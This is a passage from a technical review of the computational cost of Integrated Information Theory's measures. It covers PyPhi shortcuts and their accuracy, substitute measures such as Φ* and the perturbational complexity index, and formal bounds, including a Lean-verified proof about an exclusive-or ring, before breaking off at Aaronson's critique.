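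The same method works for mechanisms and purviews, with about 16^n combinations. Both 5^n and 16^n are fixed powers of the number of states, so given the full TPM, the complexes and distinctions can be computed in polynomial time. So can Φ, unless there are many tied purviews to compare. The explosion in partitions comes from searching by enumeration.

This is little comfort for a large circuit, whose TPM nobody could write down. The natural input there is the wiring list, and relative to that list even 2^n steps are exponentially many. At least one of IIT's quantities is provably hard to compute from the wiring. Take n units, each of which turns ON if at least one of two particular units was ON, and start with all of them ON. The next state is certain to be all ON, so under the 2023 formula the intrinsic information on the effect side is

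ii = n − log₂(number of present states that lead to all ON)

Anyone who can compute ii exactly can therefore count the ways to satisfy a list of conditions of the form "this or that". Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that this counting problem is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. A fast general method for computing ii would also provide a fast way to solve all those problems.

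The argument does not apply to φ_s, and there seems to be no published proof that φ_s or Φ is hard to compute from a wiring list. I expect φ_s to be hard because finding the minimum partition closely resembles the "sparsest cut" problem, which is known to be NP-hard. That problem is to find a division that cuts few connections relative to the sizes of the two sides. But this resemblance does not prove that φ_s is hard, and a search over a huge number of partitions is not necessarily slow. For example, *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) uses submodularity, a diminishing-returns property of the mutual information used in the first version of IIT, to find the best two-part division without trying them all.

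A hardness proof would also not rule out shortcuts for particular networks. For example, Tanabe's formula makes φ_s as easy to calculate for a copying ring of a million units as for a ring of five.

### What faster machines would add

If each added unit multiplies the running time by 53, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only 1.7 more units in the same time, and one a million times faster can handle 3.5 more. Using 32 cores instead of one, as in the 2018 timings, adds less than one unit. If computers doubled in speed every two years, it would take over eleven years to add each further unit.

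Slower growth makes better use of the same hardware. The table ignores smaller factors such as n:

| Task | Growth per unit | Units gained, 1,000 times faster | Units gained, a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPhi's worst case, IIT 3.0 | 53-fold | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| PyPhi on rings of majority gates | 25-fold | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Finding distinctions by dynamic programming | 16-fold | 2.5 | 5.0 |
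| Finding complexes by dynamic programming | 5-fold | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Reading through the TPM once | 2-fold | 10.0 | 19.9 |

A better algorithm could therefore raise the limit for finding complexes from about a dozen units to perhaps 20, which would be useful for testing conjectures. It would not make the computation feasible for a brain or a processor. Going from 12 units to 100 would require a speed-up by a factor of more than 10^150 at PyPhi's worst-case rate, and by a factor of about 3 × 10^26 just to read the table.

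## Approximations and substitute measures

Faster computers add only a few units to the size of system for which Φ can be calculated exactly, so researchers have also looked for ways to calculate less. Some keep IIT's definitions but skip part of the search. Others compute a different quantity, usually from recorded activity, and hope that it rises and falls with Φ. People often call both approaches "approximations", but a substitute quantity may have no fixed relationship to Φ. Skipping part of the search may miss the exact value, but in small networks researchers can measure the error.

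### Cutting one unit at a time

Under IIT 3.0, a program had to try every one-way cut of a candidate system and derive a new cause–effect structure for each. PyPhi's optional "cut one" setting tries only the cuts that sever all the inputs or all the outputs of a single unit. For a system of ten units, this reduces the number of cuts from 1,022 to 20.

Leaving cases out of a search for a minimum cannot lower the result, so the cut one approximation never underestimates a candidate's Φ. The highest value it finds in the network is therefore at least as high as the true Φ of the complex. That value may belong to the wrong candidate, however, because the approximation can overestimate another candidate's Φ by enough to rank it above the real complex.

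Mayner and colleagues timed the setting on their rings of majority gates. It reduced the time for seven gates from 2.75 hours to 0.63 and for five gates from 16 seconds to 12, but made no difference for three. The seven-gate ring needs a ninth as many cuts (14 instead of 126), but the calculation ran only about four times faster. The 32 processor cores probably explain much of the difference, since they can test 14 cuts in one round and 126 in four. The reduction in cuts is greater for larger networks, but each remaining cut still requires computing a whole structure. At the worst-case growth rate, the 51-fold reduction for ten units offsets the added computation from about one extra unit.

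PyPhi's *Loading a configuration*, a documentation page for the older version, recommends the cut one setting for modular, sparse or homogeneous networks. The recommendation for modular networks is puzzling. If two tightly linked groups of five units are only weakly connected to each other, the least damaging cut separates the groups, and that cut is never evaluated under this setting.

The setting is not safe to use with IIT 4.0, where the correction for size means that testing fewer partitions can also make φ_s too low. For the six-unit copying ring, cut one would give a φ_s of 1 instead of 2 under the 2023 formula. Cut one can also make φ_s too high. Suppose six units form two groups of three, where severing the links from one group to the other loses 0.1 ibits and isolating any single unit loses 1. Cut one again gives 1, but the ratio for the cut between the groups shows that φ_s is at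 most 0.33. PyPhi's listed settings for IIT 4.0 no longer include cut one.

### Assuming that a cut creates nothing new

Cutting connections usually weakens or destroys distinctions (called concepts in IIT 3.0), but it can also create them. PyPhi therefore rechecks every mechanism to derive the structure of the cut system. With the "no new concepts" setting, it rechecks only the mechanisms that specified a distinction before the cut. This leaves less than a tenth as many to check if 6 of 63 mechanisms did, but saves almost nothing if nearly all of them did.

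PyPhi's *Magic Cuts*, a page of worked examples, shows how a cut can create a distinction. Three units, A, B and C, follow Rule 110, a cellular automaton rule in which each unit's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours'. All three are OFF. The intact network never produces a state with exactly two units OFF, so if two are OFF, the third must be too. The three units together therefore have no irreducible cause. When the connections from A and B to C are cut, C's next state depends only on its own previous state, with a 50% chance of ON if it was OFF and 75% if it was ON. C's state then carries information that the states of A and B do not, and the three units together become a distinction with a φ of 1/3. In another example, the same three mechanisms exist before and after the cut, but their total φ rises from 0.595 to 0.631.

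PyPhi's developers say such cases are rare but warn that ignoring them can lead to the wrong complex. Mayner and colleagues add that the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on Φ.

The shortcut saves no computation under IIT 4.0, because computing φ_s does not involve distinctions. The setting still appears in the 4.0 configuration file, where PyPhi's developers label it in a comment as belonging to IIT 3.0.

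### Leaving out mechanisms, units or detail

PyPhi can analyse chosen mechanisms one by one, which Mayner and colleagues consider especially useful when the full calculation is infeasible. A researcher could, for example, analyse only mechanisms of up to three units. In a complex of 20 units, that would mean analysing 1,350 of the 1,048,575 possible mechanisms.

Under IIT 4.0, leaving out mechanisms can only lower Φ, apart from complications with ties, because the remaining distinctions and relations keep their values. In the exclusive-or ring that Mayeux studied, for example, only arcs of three or more units form distinctions. If the ring has 20 units, considering only mechanisms of up to three units captures 20 of the 341 distinctions. Considering only those of up to two units captures none and gives a Φ of zero.

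Limiting the size of purviews as well would remove the guarantee. If a mechanism's strongest effect does not match the complex's effect state, the mechanism contributes no distinction. But a program that skips this effect because its purview is too large may select a weaker one that matches, and so add a distinction that should not exist. Under IIT 3.0, even limiting mechanisms alone changed Φ unpredictably, because Φ measured the distance between two structures and both would be incomplete.

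Another option is to analyse only part of a network. IIT 3.0 defined the complex as the candidate with the highest Φ, so the Φ of any part was a lower bound on the Φ of the complex. IIT 4.0 uses φ_s to select the complex instead. The φ_s of a part is still a lower bound on the highest φ_s in the network, but its Φ may exceed that of the complex, because a part with a lower φ_s can have a higher Φ.

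One can also assume that the whole network is the complex, but this saves little computation under IIT 4.0 because the smaller candidates it skips have few partitions.

Merging units into larger ones shrinks the problem much faster. Grouping twelve units into six pairs, for example, cuts the number of possible mechanisms from 4,095 to 63. But the resulting error can be very large in either direction. In a two-unit example by Marshall and colleagues, merging raised φ_s more than a hundredfold under the 2023 formula. A poorly chosen grouping can instead eliminate integration. Merging also doesn't reduce the size of the input, because the modeller still needs the TPM of the small units.

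### How accurate the shortcuts were

Nilsen, Juel and Marshall ran the most thorough accuracy test, in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* (2019). They computed the exact Φ of IIT 3.0 for 2,032 random networks and compared it with several shortcuts, both state by state and for each network's highest-Φ state. The networks had three units (131 networks), four (675), five (866) or six (360). They had no noise, and a unit turned ON if its active excitatory inputs outnumbered its active inhibitory ones.

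| Shortcut | Correlation, state by state | Correlation, highest Φ |
|---|---|---|
| No new concepts | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Cut one | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Complex assumed to be all units left after removing those that cannot belong | 0.955 | 0.987 |
| Complex assumed to be the whole network | 0.936 | 0.977 |
| Five randomly chosen states instead of all | – | 0.859 |

As expected, the cut one approximation gave values that were too high, by about 2% for individual states and 4% for the maximum, while assuming that the whole network was the complex tended to give values that were too low. Sampling one state instead of five lowered the correlation to 0.688, and sampling 15 raised it to 0.893.

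These figures are weak evidence about larger networks. In a network of three units, every way of dividing the units in two isolates one of them, so cut one tests all six possible cuts and is exact. With six units, it tests 12 of 62 cuts, and with 20 it would test 40 of more than a million, where its accuracy is unknown. Nilsen and colleagues say only that agreement in small networks is a minimum requirement. They found that the shortcuts did not greatly reduce computing time. All of them still need the full TPM, and the computation they require still grows exponentially.

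The results also have little bearing on current versions of the theory. All 2,032 networks are deterministic, so under the revised formula each would have a φ_s of zero at the level of its individual units, leaving no variation to correlate. One result is more relevant to IIT 4.0, which allows partitions into any number of parts. On a subset of the networks, Nilsen and colleagues replaced the usual two-part mechanism partitions with a scheme that allows more parts. The two sets of values agreed closely but not exactly, with one explaining 92% of the variance in the other when compared state by state and 97% when only the maximum values were compared.

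### Measures that need only a recording

Substitute measures avoid the TPM. Most start from a recording, such as the voltages at a set of electrodes, and ask how well the system's past predicts its present. The simplest is called whole-minus-sum:

Φ = I(past of the whole; present of the whole) − Σ I(past of a part; present of that part)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, introduced two similar measures because the Φ of the time applied only to discrete, memoryless systems, which are rare in biology. They also remarked that their findings pose a problem for theories that give the measured quantities a physical meaning.

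Whole-minus-sum can be negative. Suppose two unconnected units switch ON and OFF together, each following only its own past. The pair's past predicts its present perfectly, giving 1 bit of information, and each unit's past gives 1 bit about its own present. The result is 1 − 2 = −1 bit because the two units carry the same information, which the formula subtracts twice.

Decoding-based measures avoid this. In *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (2016), Oizumi, Amari and colleagues proposed Φ*, the information lost when the past is worked out from the present using a model that ignores every influence between the parts, instead of the true probabilities. For the two flipping units that model is correct, so Φ* is zero.

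Geometric measures treat each probability distribution as a point in a space and take the distance from the real system to the nearest split system, in which the parts do not influence each other. *Complexity as Causal Information Integration* points out that both the split system and the distance can be defined in several ways, each giving a different measure. For instance, a measure called stochastic interaction also removes any remaining correlation between the parts' present states, whereas the geometric measure Φ_G keeps it.

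Two small systems are enough to show that the measures differ. In the first, two units copy each other perfectly, and an experimenter keeps resetting them so that all four states are equally common. The second is the pair whose units flip together.

| Measure | Units copying each other | Units flipping in step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | 2 | −1 |
| Mutual information between the parts | 2 | 1 |
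| Stochastic interaction | 2 | 0 |
| Φ* | 2 | 0 |
| Φ_G | 1 | 0 |
| φ_s, 2023 formula | 2 | 0 |
| φ_s, revised formula | 0 | 0 |

Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classified possible measures by how they split the system, which distributions they compare and how they compare them. These choices give 420 combinations. Requiring a few attractive properties left only a handful, some of them identical.

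### Faster searches for the weakest division

Most substitute measures still require searching for the weakest division of the system, but they usually consider only divisions into two parts and ignore direction. A system of N elements has 2^(N−1) − 1 such divisions, which is 524,287 for 20 elements and about 6 × 10^29 for 100.

Queyranne's algorithm searches these without trying them all. It requires a measure that is symmetric, meaning that it doesn't matter which of the two parts one names first, and submodular, meaning that it shows diminishing returns as elements join a group. Hidaka and Oizumi, in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017), describe the procedure:

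1. List the elements, each time adding the one most tightly bound to those already listed.
2. Take the last two elements, t and u. Submodularity guarantees that, of all divisions that separate t from u, the best is the one that isolates u. Record its value.
3. Merge t and u into a single element and start again, until only one element remains.
4. Choose the best of the N − 1 recorded divisions.

The method always finds the minimum. If the best division separates t from u, step 2 has already recorded a division just as good. If it keeps them together, merging them does not rule it out. The number of evaluations grows as N³, so 20 elements require about 8,000 and 100 require about a million.

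The algorithm is guaranteed to find the right division when the measure is the mutual information between the parts. Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, also tried it on stochastic interaction and Φ_G, which are not submodular and so lack this guarantee. The algorithm still found the right division almost every time.

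None of this transfers directly to φ_s. IIT 4.0 distinguishes a cut from A to B from a cut from B to A, so its measure is not symmetric, and the theory also allows more than two parts. The correction for size is another obstacle, because dividing a submodular measure by the number of connections generally makes it no longer submodular. Leaving the correction out also has a drawback. Toker and Sommer, in *Information integration in large brain networks* (2019), object that existing optimisation methods either take too long or tend to split off one element from all the rest, which is an unlikely way for a brain to divide.

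Toker and Sommer use spectral clustering instead. They treat the correlations between recorded signals as the strengths of links in a network, then use a standard calculation to divide the network into well-connected groups. In simulated networks of 14 to 16 coupled oscillators, where an exhaustive search covers at most 32,767 divisions, the method could find the exact answer. They also tested networks of 50 to 300 oscillators. A network of 300 has about 10^90 divisions, too many to search, so they cut each network into halves to know the right answer in advance. The method came close to that answer, but the test is fairly easy because a real brain has no such clean break.

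### How far the measures disagree

Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, computed six candidate measures on the same simulated networks. Each network had eight units with continuous states that depended linearly on the previous states, plus noise. No two measures agreed consistently across all the analyses, and only some behaved as expected of a measure that is high when parts are both specialised and well connected. So a result for one measure may not hold for another, even when both are written Φ.

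Nilsen and colleagues compared several substitutes with exact values of Φ. Most substitutes give one number for a whole recording, so the study used each network's highest Φ in any state. It reported rank correlations, which measure how similarly two quantities order the networks.

| Substitute | Input | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Φ of IIT 2.0 (2008) | TPM | 0.838 |
| Number of states the network can reach | TPM | 0.827 |
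| Φ* | Activity | 0.816 |
| Compressibility of the activity | Activity | 0.722 |
| Variety of states visited | Activity | 0.711 |
| Stochastic interaction | Activity | 0.537 |
| Mutual information between the parts | Activity | 0.306 |

The last row is unfortunate for Queyranne's algorithm, which is exact for the measure that tracked Φ worst.

Even the stronger correlations partly reflect easy cases, because many of the networks were either reducible, with a Φ of 0, or simple loops, with a Φ of 1. Without these, the correlation fell to 0.703 for the number of reachable states, 0.698 for Φ* and 0.616 for compressibility. For most of the substitutes, low values went with low Φ, but high values went with a wide range of Φ. Nilsen and colleagues suggest using them as negative markers, to identify networks that probably have little integrated information. High values can mislead partly because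 most substitutes sever connections in both directions at once, so they can indicate integration in a network whose signals only run one way, which has none according to IIT.

Also, a measure that agrees with an older version of Φ may not agree with a newer one. Griffith computed the cause side of integrated information for 18 deterministic two-unit networks under successive versions of the theory, averaging over states. In one network, one unit turns ON if both units were ON, and the other turns ON if at least one was. This network's value was 0.877 under the 2008 version, 1.623 under the 2014 version and zero under the 2023 version. For a network whose two units copy each other, the value was 2 under all three.

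Griffith's own measure uses synergy, the information that several sources provide together but not separately. It gives 0.750 for the first of these networks and zero for the second. He argues that copying does not combine information, and that a brain whose two hemispheres only exchanged their states would not have a single experience. IIT's proponents count the exchange as integration because neither unit's next state depends on its own current state. A better estimate of Φ would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what integration means.

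### The perturbational complexity index

The most successful substitute is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which researchers use with patients. They stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse from outside the head and record the brain's electrical response with electrodes on the scalp. PCI measures how varied that response is, so it is high when the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. A response that stays near the site of the pulse, or looks much the same at every electrode, gives a low index because it can be described briefly.

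Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues report in their review that the perturbational complexity index (PCI) is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest. Doctors can also use it to assess brain-injured patients, whose behaviour may not reveal whether they are conscious. Like IIT, the method relies on perturbing the system instead of only observing it, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone would have developed it without some version of the theory.

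They also deny that PCI or any other measure from brain recordings approximates Φ. For them, an approximation requires that both quantities be well defined and that the difference between them can be bounded. Newtonian mechanics approximates a rocket's path under general relativity in this sense. Gross domestic product, by contrast, is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, since no formula connects the two. They consider PCI a proxy too, partly because they hold that Φ is not well defined for a brain. Their standard also excludes some of the shortcuts, since "cut one" bounds the error on one side only and "no new concepts" does not bound it at all.

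A proxy can still be useful when researchers can calibrate it against something. They can compare the perturbational complexity index (PCI) with people's reports, once awake, of whether they were experiencing anything. This works whether or not IIT is true, so it provides little support for IIT's formulas. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues note that the PCI results fit weaker versions of the theory and arguably its rival, global neuronal workspace theory.

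Chips provide no reference cases for calibrating the perturbational complexity index (PCI), because whether any chip is conscious is in dispute. A threshold from human patients would not help. If a computer accurately simulated a brain and its response to a magnetic pulse, the simulated recording would have the same PCI as the original on any hardware, but under IIT, whether the computer is conscious depends on its hardware. PCI also does not give any part of a cause–effect structure. It is a single number for the response to a pulse and does not identify the complex's units, its distinctions or their overlaps.

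### Recent work on brains and neural networks

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 extend substitute measures to larger or more complicated systems. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (Liardi, Blackburne and colleagues, 2025) introduces M-information, which captures dependence among many components at once. The researchers compute it by convex optimisation, for which efficient methods exist, and so avoid exponential growth in computation. The measure reflected states of consciousness in recordings from macaques and mice. As with PCI, it was calibrated against the subjects' known states.

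Other researchers use exact values where the system is small enough. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, trained simulated agents to avoid the walls of a racetrack and computed four measures on the agents' internal models: one in the style of IIT 2.0, the Φ of IIT 3.0, and both Φ and φ_s from IIT 4.0. Computing the first doesn't require a search for a partition. It is the sum, over all units, of the information that the other units' past states give about a unit's next state beyond what that unit's own past gives. Agents that predicted their surroundings better tended to have more integrated information, but the correlation was weak in some cases and grew with the size of the model.

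*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) computes the exact φ_s for networks of four and five units, testing 150 and 1,061 cuts respectively. It also computes a variant that chooses the cut with the smallest loss, without dividing by the number of connections. The two calculations are otherwise identical, so any difference between their values comes from that division. Such comparisons can isolate the effect of one part of the definition, but only for networks small enough that the full measure can also be computed.

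For language models, researchers have mostly used integrated information decomposition. This method splits the information that two components' past carries about their joint future into what either component provides alone and what only the two together provide. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies it to attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another, and counts each generated token (a word or piece of a word) as one time step. The paper acknowledges that such models have no natural time scale and that other choices are possible. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to pairs of heads or layers. It assumes that their activity follows a bell-shaped distribution and excludes pairs with fewer than five time steps.

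Working with pairs keeps the calculation manageable, because a thousand heads form 499,500 pairs but more than 10^300 subsets. But pairwise measures can miss integration entirely. In Mayeux's exclusive-or ring, each unit's next state depends on three units. If all states are equally likely, the present states of any two units give no information about their next states, so every pairwise measure is zero, even though the ring's φ_s is at least 4 under the 2023 formula.

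*Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs* (2026) replaces Φ, which would take too long to compute, with a score based on intrinsic information alone, and uses that score as a reward in training. The score leaves out integration, and the paper states that a model with a high score is not necessarily conscious. The score also describes the tokens a program produces, whereas IIT is about the physical units that run the program.

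## Bounds and proofs that replace calculation

A substitute measure gives a number for a large system, but its distance from Φ is usually unknown. The alternative is to keep IIT's definitions and prove a bound on φ_s or Φ instead of calculating the exact value. Such a bound can hold for networks of every size, including those that no program could evaluate.

### A ceiling for any system

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi began with a single mechanism and asked how large its φ could be. As in partitions of a whole system, losing one input can at most halve a unit's probability, so each connection is worth at most 1 ibit. A mechanism of |M| units has |M| × |Z| possible connections to a purview of |Z| units, so on both the cause and the effect side

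φ ≤ |M| × |Z|

Three units can therefore have at most 12 ibits over a purview of four, whatever rules they follow.

A mechanism reaches this limit only if every connection is worth a full ibit. Suppose C turns ON only when A and B are both ON, and both are ON now. Together they make C certain to turn ON, whereas its chance would be 1/4 if both inputs were random. Each connection is worth 1 ibit, and AB reaches its maximum of 2 over C. (All the cuts then tie at 1 ibit per connection, so this depends on giving ties to the largest loss.)

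The parts of AB fall short of their maximum φ. If only A's state is known, C has a 50% chance of turning ON, and A's φ over C is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5, half its maximum. If C copied A, A would reach its maximum of 1, but B would add nothing and the φ of AB over C would be zero. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove that this trade-off is general. If a mechanism reaches its maximum over some purview, no mechanism inside it or containing it can reach its own maximum over a purview that shares a unit with that one. Any system of more than one unit has fewer non-overlapping purviews than mechanisms, so some of its mechanisms must fall short.

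Mechanisms that only partly overlap also limit each other's φ. Suppose three units are all OFF, and each will be OFF next if it and at least one other unit are OFF now. Every pair determines its own next state with certainty and has four connections within it, including each unit's connection to itself, which allows up to 4 ibits. But if unit A loses its input from unit B, A still has a 3/4 chance of being OFF, so that connection contributes only log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 ibits. The minimum partition cuts the two connections between A and B, so the pair's φ on the effect side is only 0.83 ibits.

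Adding up the limits for all mechanisms in a system of N units, each with the whole system as its purview, gives at most (N²/2) × 2^N ibits for the distinctions. A relation's φ_r cannot exceed the φ_d of its weakest distinction, which is at most N², and there are fewer than 2^(2^N − 1) relations. Φ therefore grows no faster than N² × 2^(2^N). The full formula gives these ceilings for small complexes, next to the Φ values of three published examples:

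| Units | Ceiling on Φ (ibits) | Φ of a published example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 37 | – |
| 3 | 1,306 | 21.01 |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10^10 | 22.26 |
| 6 | 3.4 × 10^20 | 11,452 |

The ceiling on Φ is informative for one or two units. For six units, it is about 10^16 times the Φ of the lattice in the last row. The ceiling could show that a machine made of one-unit complexes contains very little consciousness by IIT's standards, but it barely constrains the Φ of a large complex.

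### How close a network can come

To see how much of this range networks can use, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi generalised the three-unit example to systems of four to eight units in which every mechanism of one chosen size determines its own next state. Because the units are interchangeable, only about K/2 + 1 partitions could be the minimum for a mechanism of K units over itself. For six units, that leaves four partitions to test instead of 1,444,149.

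The total φ of the distinctions in these systems grew roughly as 2^N and came very close to a numerical limit derived from the same symmetry. Mid-sized mechanisms contributed the most. In a 12-unit system, seven-unit mechanisms have the largest total. There are more six-unit mechanisms, but each seven-unit mechanism can have a higher φ. The total φ of the relations grew faster than exponentially. Random transition tables gave lower totals, even when the researchers kept the best of 100 attempts, and noisy tables generally gave lower totals than deterministic ones.

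Zaeemzadeh and Tononi suspect that their numerical limit holds for all systems but have not proved it. They also have no closed formula for it, and each construction is optimal in only one of its states. More importantly, they did not require their systems to be complexes. When the chosen mechanism size is one, for instance, every unit just copies itself. The distinctions then add up to N ibits, but φ_s for the whole system is zero because the units do not interact. The constructions therefore do not show whether Φ can grow this fast in a system that counts as a single conscious system under IIT.

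### A ring that is provably a complex

Mayeux answered part of that question in October 2026 with his exclusive-or ring of N units. Each unit reads itself and its next two neighbours, and turns ON if an odd number of those three were ON. He proved that for every N of at least 8 that is not divisible by 3, the whole ring is a complex in every state. He also proved a lower bound on Φ for the state in which all the units are ON. The ring never leaves this state, because every unit reads three ON units, which is an odd number.

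The condition on N makes the ring reversible, so each state has exactly one predecessor. In a ring of six, the repeating pattern ON, ON, OFF puts exactly two ON units in every group of three neighbours, and every unit turns OFF. The all-OFF state also leads to all OFF, so all OFF has more than one possible predecessor. Patterns like this fit around the ring only when N is a multiple of 3. For other N, the calculation for causes gives the same losses as the calculation for effects, so one argument covers both.

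The exclusive-or rule simplifies the partitions further. If a partition cuts a unit's input from one neighbour, the probability of the unit's actual next state drops from 1 to 1/2. Cutting the input from the other neighbour as well leaves it at 1/2. Each unit with a severed input, which Mayeux calls damaged, therefore adds exactly 1 ibit to the partition's loss, so φ_s can be found by counting damaged units.

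What remains is to find the lowest ratio of damaged units to the normaliser N(θ), the number of connections that the partition could affect. Mayeux classified every partition that damages up to three units and compared them with one partition into three arcs that damages four. For a ring of 20, his formulas give:

| Damaged units | N(θ) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0.053 |
| 2 | at most 100 | at least 0.020 |
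| 3 | at most 128 | at least 0.023 |
| 4, arcs of six, seven and seven units | 224 | 0.018 |

The three-arc partition has a lower ratio than any partition that damages fewer units, so the minimum partition must damage at least four units, and φ_s is at least 4. (Mayeux states the theorem with "above 4", but his argument gives "at least 4", which is enough.) The same partition also limits φ_s to at most 7 in the all-ones state, however many units the ring has.

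Every smaller candidate has a gap somewhere. In the complete ring, the last two units of any arc read units beyond its end, so severing the arc's inputs damages both. If the arc ends just before a gap, its second-last unit reads nothing beyond the end except the missing unit, which now belongs to the background, and the cut damages at most one unit. Choosing the arc so that it contains half of a candidate's m units, and applying the bound that a single partition gives on φ_s, Mayeux gets

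φ_s ≤ 4m / (m + 1)

This is always below 4, and for 19 units it is 3.8. (Mayeux's formal definitions give single units a φ_s of zero, whereas IIT allows them up to 1 ibit, but the comparison holds either way.) In a ring of 20 units, this one way of choosing a cut rules out all 1,048,574 smaller candidates.

### From arcs to a bound on Φ

To bound Φ from below, Mayeux needed many distinctions that overlap. He found them in the arcs of three or more neighbouring units.

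Three adjacent units A, B and C determine A's next state, because A takes input from exactly those three. Any two of them leave that state equally likely to be on or off, so the trio has an effect that its parts lack. Two adjacent units alone determine nothing. Four adjacent units, A to D, determine the next states of both A and B. They cannot be split without leaving at least one of these states undetermined, because A and B both take input from B and C. Longer arcs cannot be split for the same reason. Two separate trios on opposite sides of the ring also determine two next states, but that mechanism can be split into the two trios without losing either effect.

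An arc also needs an irreducible cause. The present states of A, B and C depend on the past states of five units, A to E. From each present state, we can infer whether an odd or an even number of three of these units were ON. Together, the three present states leave four equally likely pasts, so the specified past has a probability of 1/4. The trio's φ_d is also 1/4. φ_d rises to 1/2 for most longer arcs and to 4 for the whole ring. Every arc's cause purview includes the arc itself.

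All arcs that contain a particular unit therefore specify that this unit was ON, and any two or more of them form a relation. In a ring of 20, Mayeux takes arcs that start one to nine places before the unit and end one to nine places after it. There are 81 of these, so there are about 2^81 relations. His proof then uses simpler and much lower figures, with N²/8 arcs (50 for this ring) and a φ_r of at least 2^(−N) / (2N), and arrives at

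Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down.

| Units | Proved lower bound on Φ (ibits) |
|---|---|
| 13 | 8.8 |
| 14 | 35.6 |
| 16 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 2.7 × 10^7 |
| 40 | 1.8 × 10^46 |

The bound is negative, and so uninformative, for 11 units or fewer, and it is far too low for larger rings. Mayeux reports that the number of distinctions involving a given unit is closer to N²/2 and that each contributes at least about 1 / (2N). For 20 units, those figures imply that Φ exceeds 10^64.

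He has not formally proved the sharper figures, because they require the exact purviews. He has also not formally proved his claim that only arcs are distinctions, which rests on exhaustive checks of rings of up to 13 units and a general criterion that he considers routine to formalise. The lower bound does not need that claim, because any further distinctions would only raise Φ. The claim matters for the upper bound, because if it holds for every N, the ring's Φ grows roughly as 2 raised to a multiple of N², far below the general ceiling.

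### What the proof assistant checked

Mayeux wrote the theorems in Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program checks every inference. This let him treat the ring size N as a variable and prove the results for all ring sizes at once. The definitions of IIT 4.0 take about 7,300 lines. The proofs about the ring take another 9,200, about 7,200 to show that it is a complex and 2,000 to prove the bound on Φ.

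Language models wrote the formal proofs, file by file, from statements Mayeux had fixed in advance. They also found the criteria for when a mechanism has an irreducible cause or effect, and produced counterexamples to lemmas he had expected to hold. Mayeux chose the ring, reduced φ_s to a count of damaged units and identified the arcs. Lean checks each step, so the result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proofs.

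Lean cannot check whether the 7,300 lines of definitions match the published theory. Mayeux kept them in a separate library, which the ring proofs import unchanged, so readers can check the match without reading the rest. He also compared his numerical results with PyPhi's.

Mayeux used the 2023 definitions, but the formula for φ_s has since been revised. Under the revised formula, every deterministic system has a φ_s of zero, so his deterministic ring is no longer a complex at the level of its individual units.

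A little noise would probably make the 20-unit ring a complex again, though with less than a hundredth of its former φ_s. Suppose each unit errs independently with the same small probability. The revised formula caps φ_s at −log₂ of the probability that all the units in a candidate behave as expected, so the cap rises with the number of units. At one error in a thousand, it is 0.029 ibits for all 20 units and 0.027 for any 19 of them. The loss across the minimum partition is still nearly 4, so the whole ring's φ_s equals its cap, and no smaller candidate can match it. The Lean proofs do not cover this case.

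Tanabe used the revised formula for his rings of noisy copying units. He proved that the minimum partition severs exactly two links at every size, and that the highest φ_s a ring can reach approaches 1 ibit as the ring grows. As in the six-unit copying ring, no smaller set of units contains a loop, so the whole ring is a complex even with a million units. But its structure is as poor as the six-unit ring's. If all the units are in the same state, Φ under the 2023 definitions is about 1.5 ibits per unit. For a ring of 20, Φ is therefore about 30 ibits, compared with more than 26 million for Mayeux's.

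### Proofs for a range of probabilities

Experimenters never know transition probabilities exactly, so proofs that tolerate some error would help. *Same behavior, different mechanism* gives one for a network of four noisy units that, like Mayeux's, respond to whether an odd number of inputs are ON. The network has 64 transition probabilities, one for each unit in each of its 16 states. The paper proves that φ_s stays above 1.004 ibits while all 64 vary independently within a stated range. The maximum for any four-unit system under the revised formula is 1.21 ibits. For reversible networks of this type, only six of the 150 possible cuts can affect whether φ_s exceeds 1.004, which makes the claim much easier to test.

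The same paper proves that some neighbouring networks have very different values of φ_s. In one region of possible networks, φ_s is below 0.273 ibits on one side of a boundary and above 0.870 on the other, even though the probabilities change smoothly across it. The jump occurs because the minimum partition is chosen by its ratio, but φ_s is its undivided loss. At the boundary, two partitions have equal ratios but can have different losses, so φ_s can jump when one replaces the other as the minimum. A search through 400 random networks found 849 such jumps, and 99% of them changed φ_s by at least a quarter.

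A theorem about an idealised circuit may therefore fail for a real one that differs only slightly. Anyone applying the theorem to the real circuit has to show that no such boundary lies between the two.

### Aaronson's grids and Tononi's reply

Proofs were part of the debate about IIT long before anyone used Lean to write them. What seems to be the first appeared in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), where the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed by hand that a very simple system can have an enormous Φ. He used an early definition of Φ that considered only divisions into two parts, A and B. The influence of A on B is the number of bits of variation in B's outputs when A's inputs are randomised and B's are held fixed. The influence of B on A is measured the same way, and the two are added. The calculation selects the division for which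 this sum is smallest relative to the size of the smaller part, and Φ is the sum itself, not the ratio. The current theory also selects a division by a ratio and then reports the value before it was divided.

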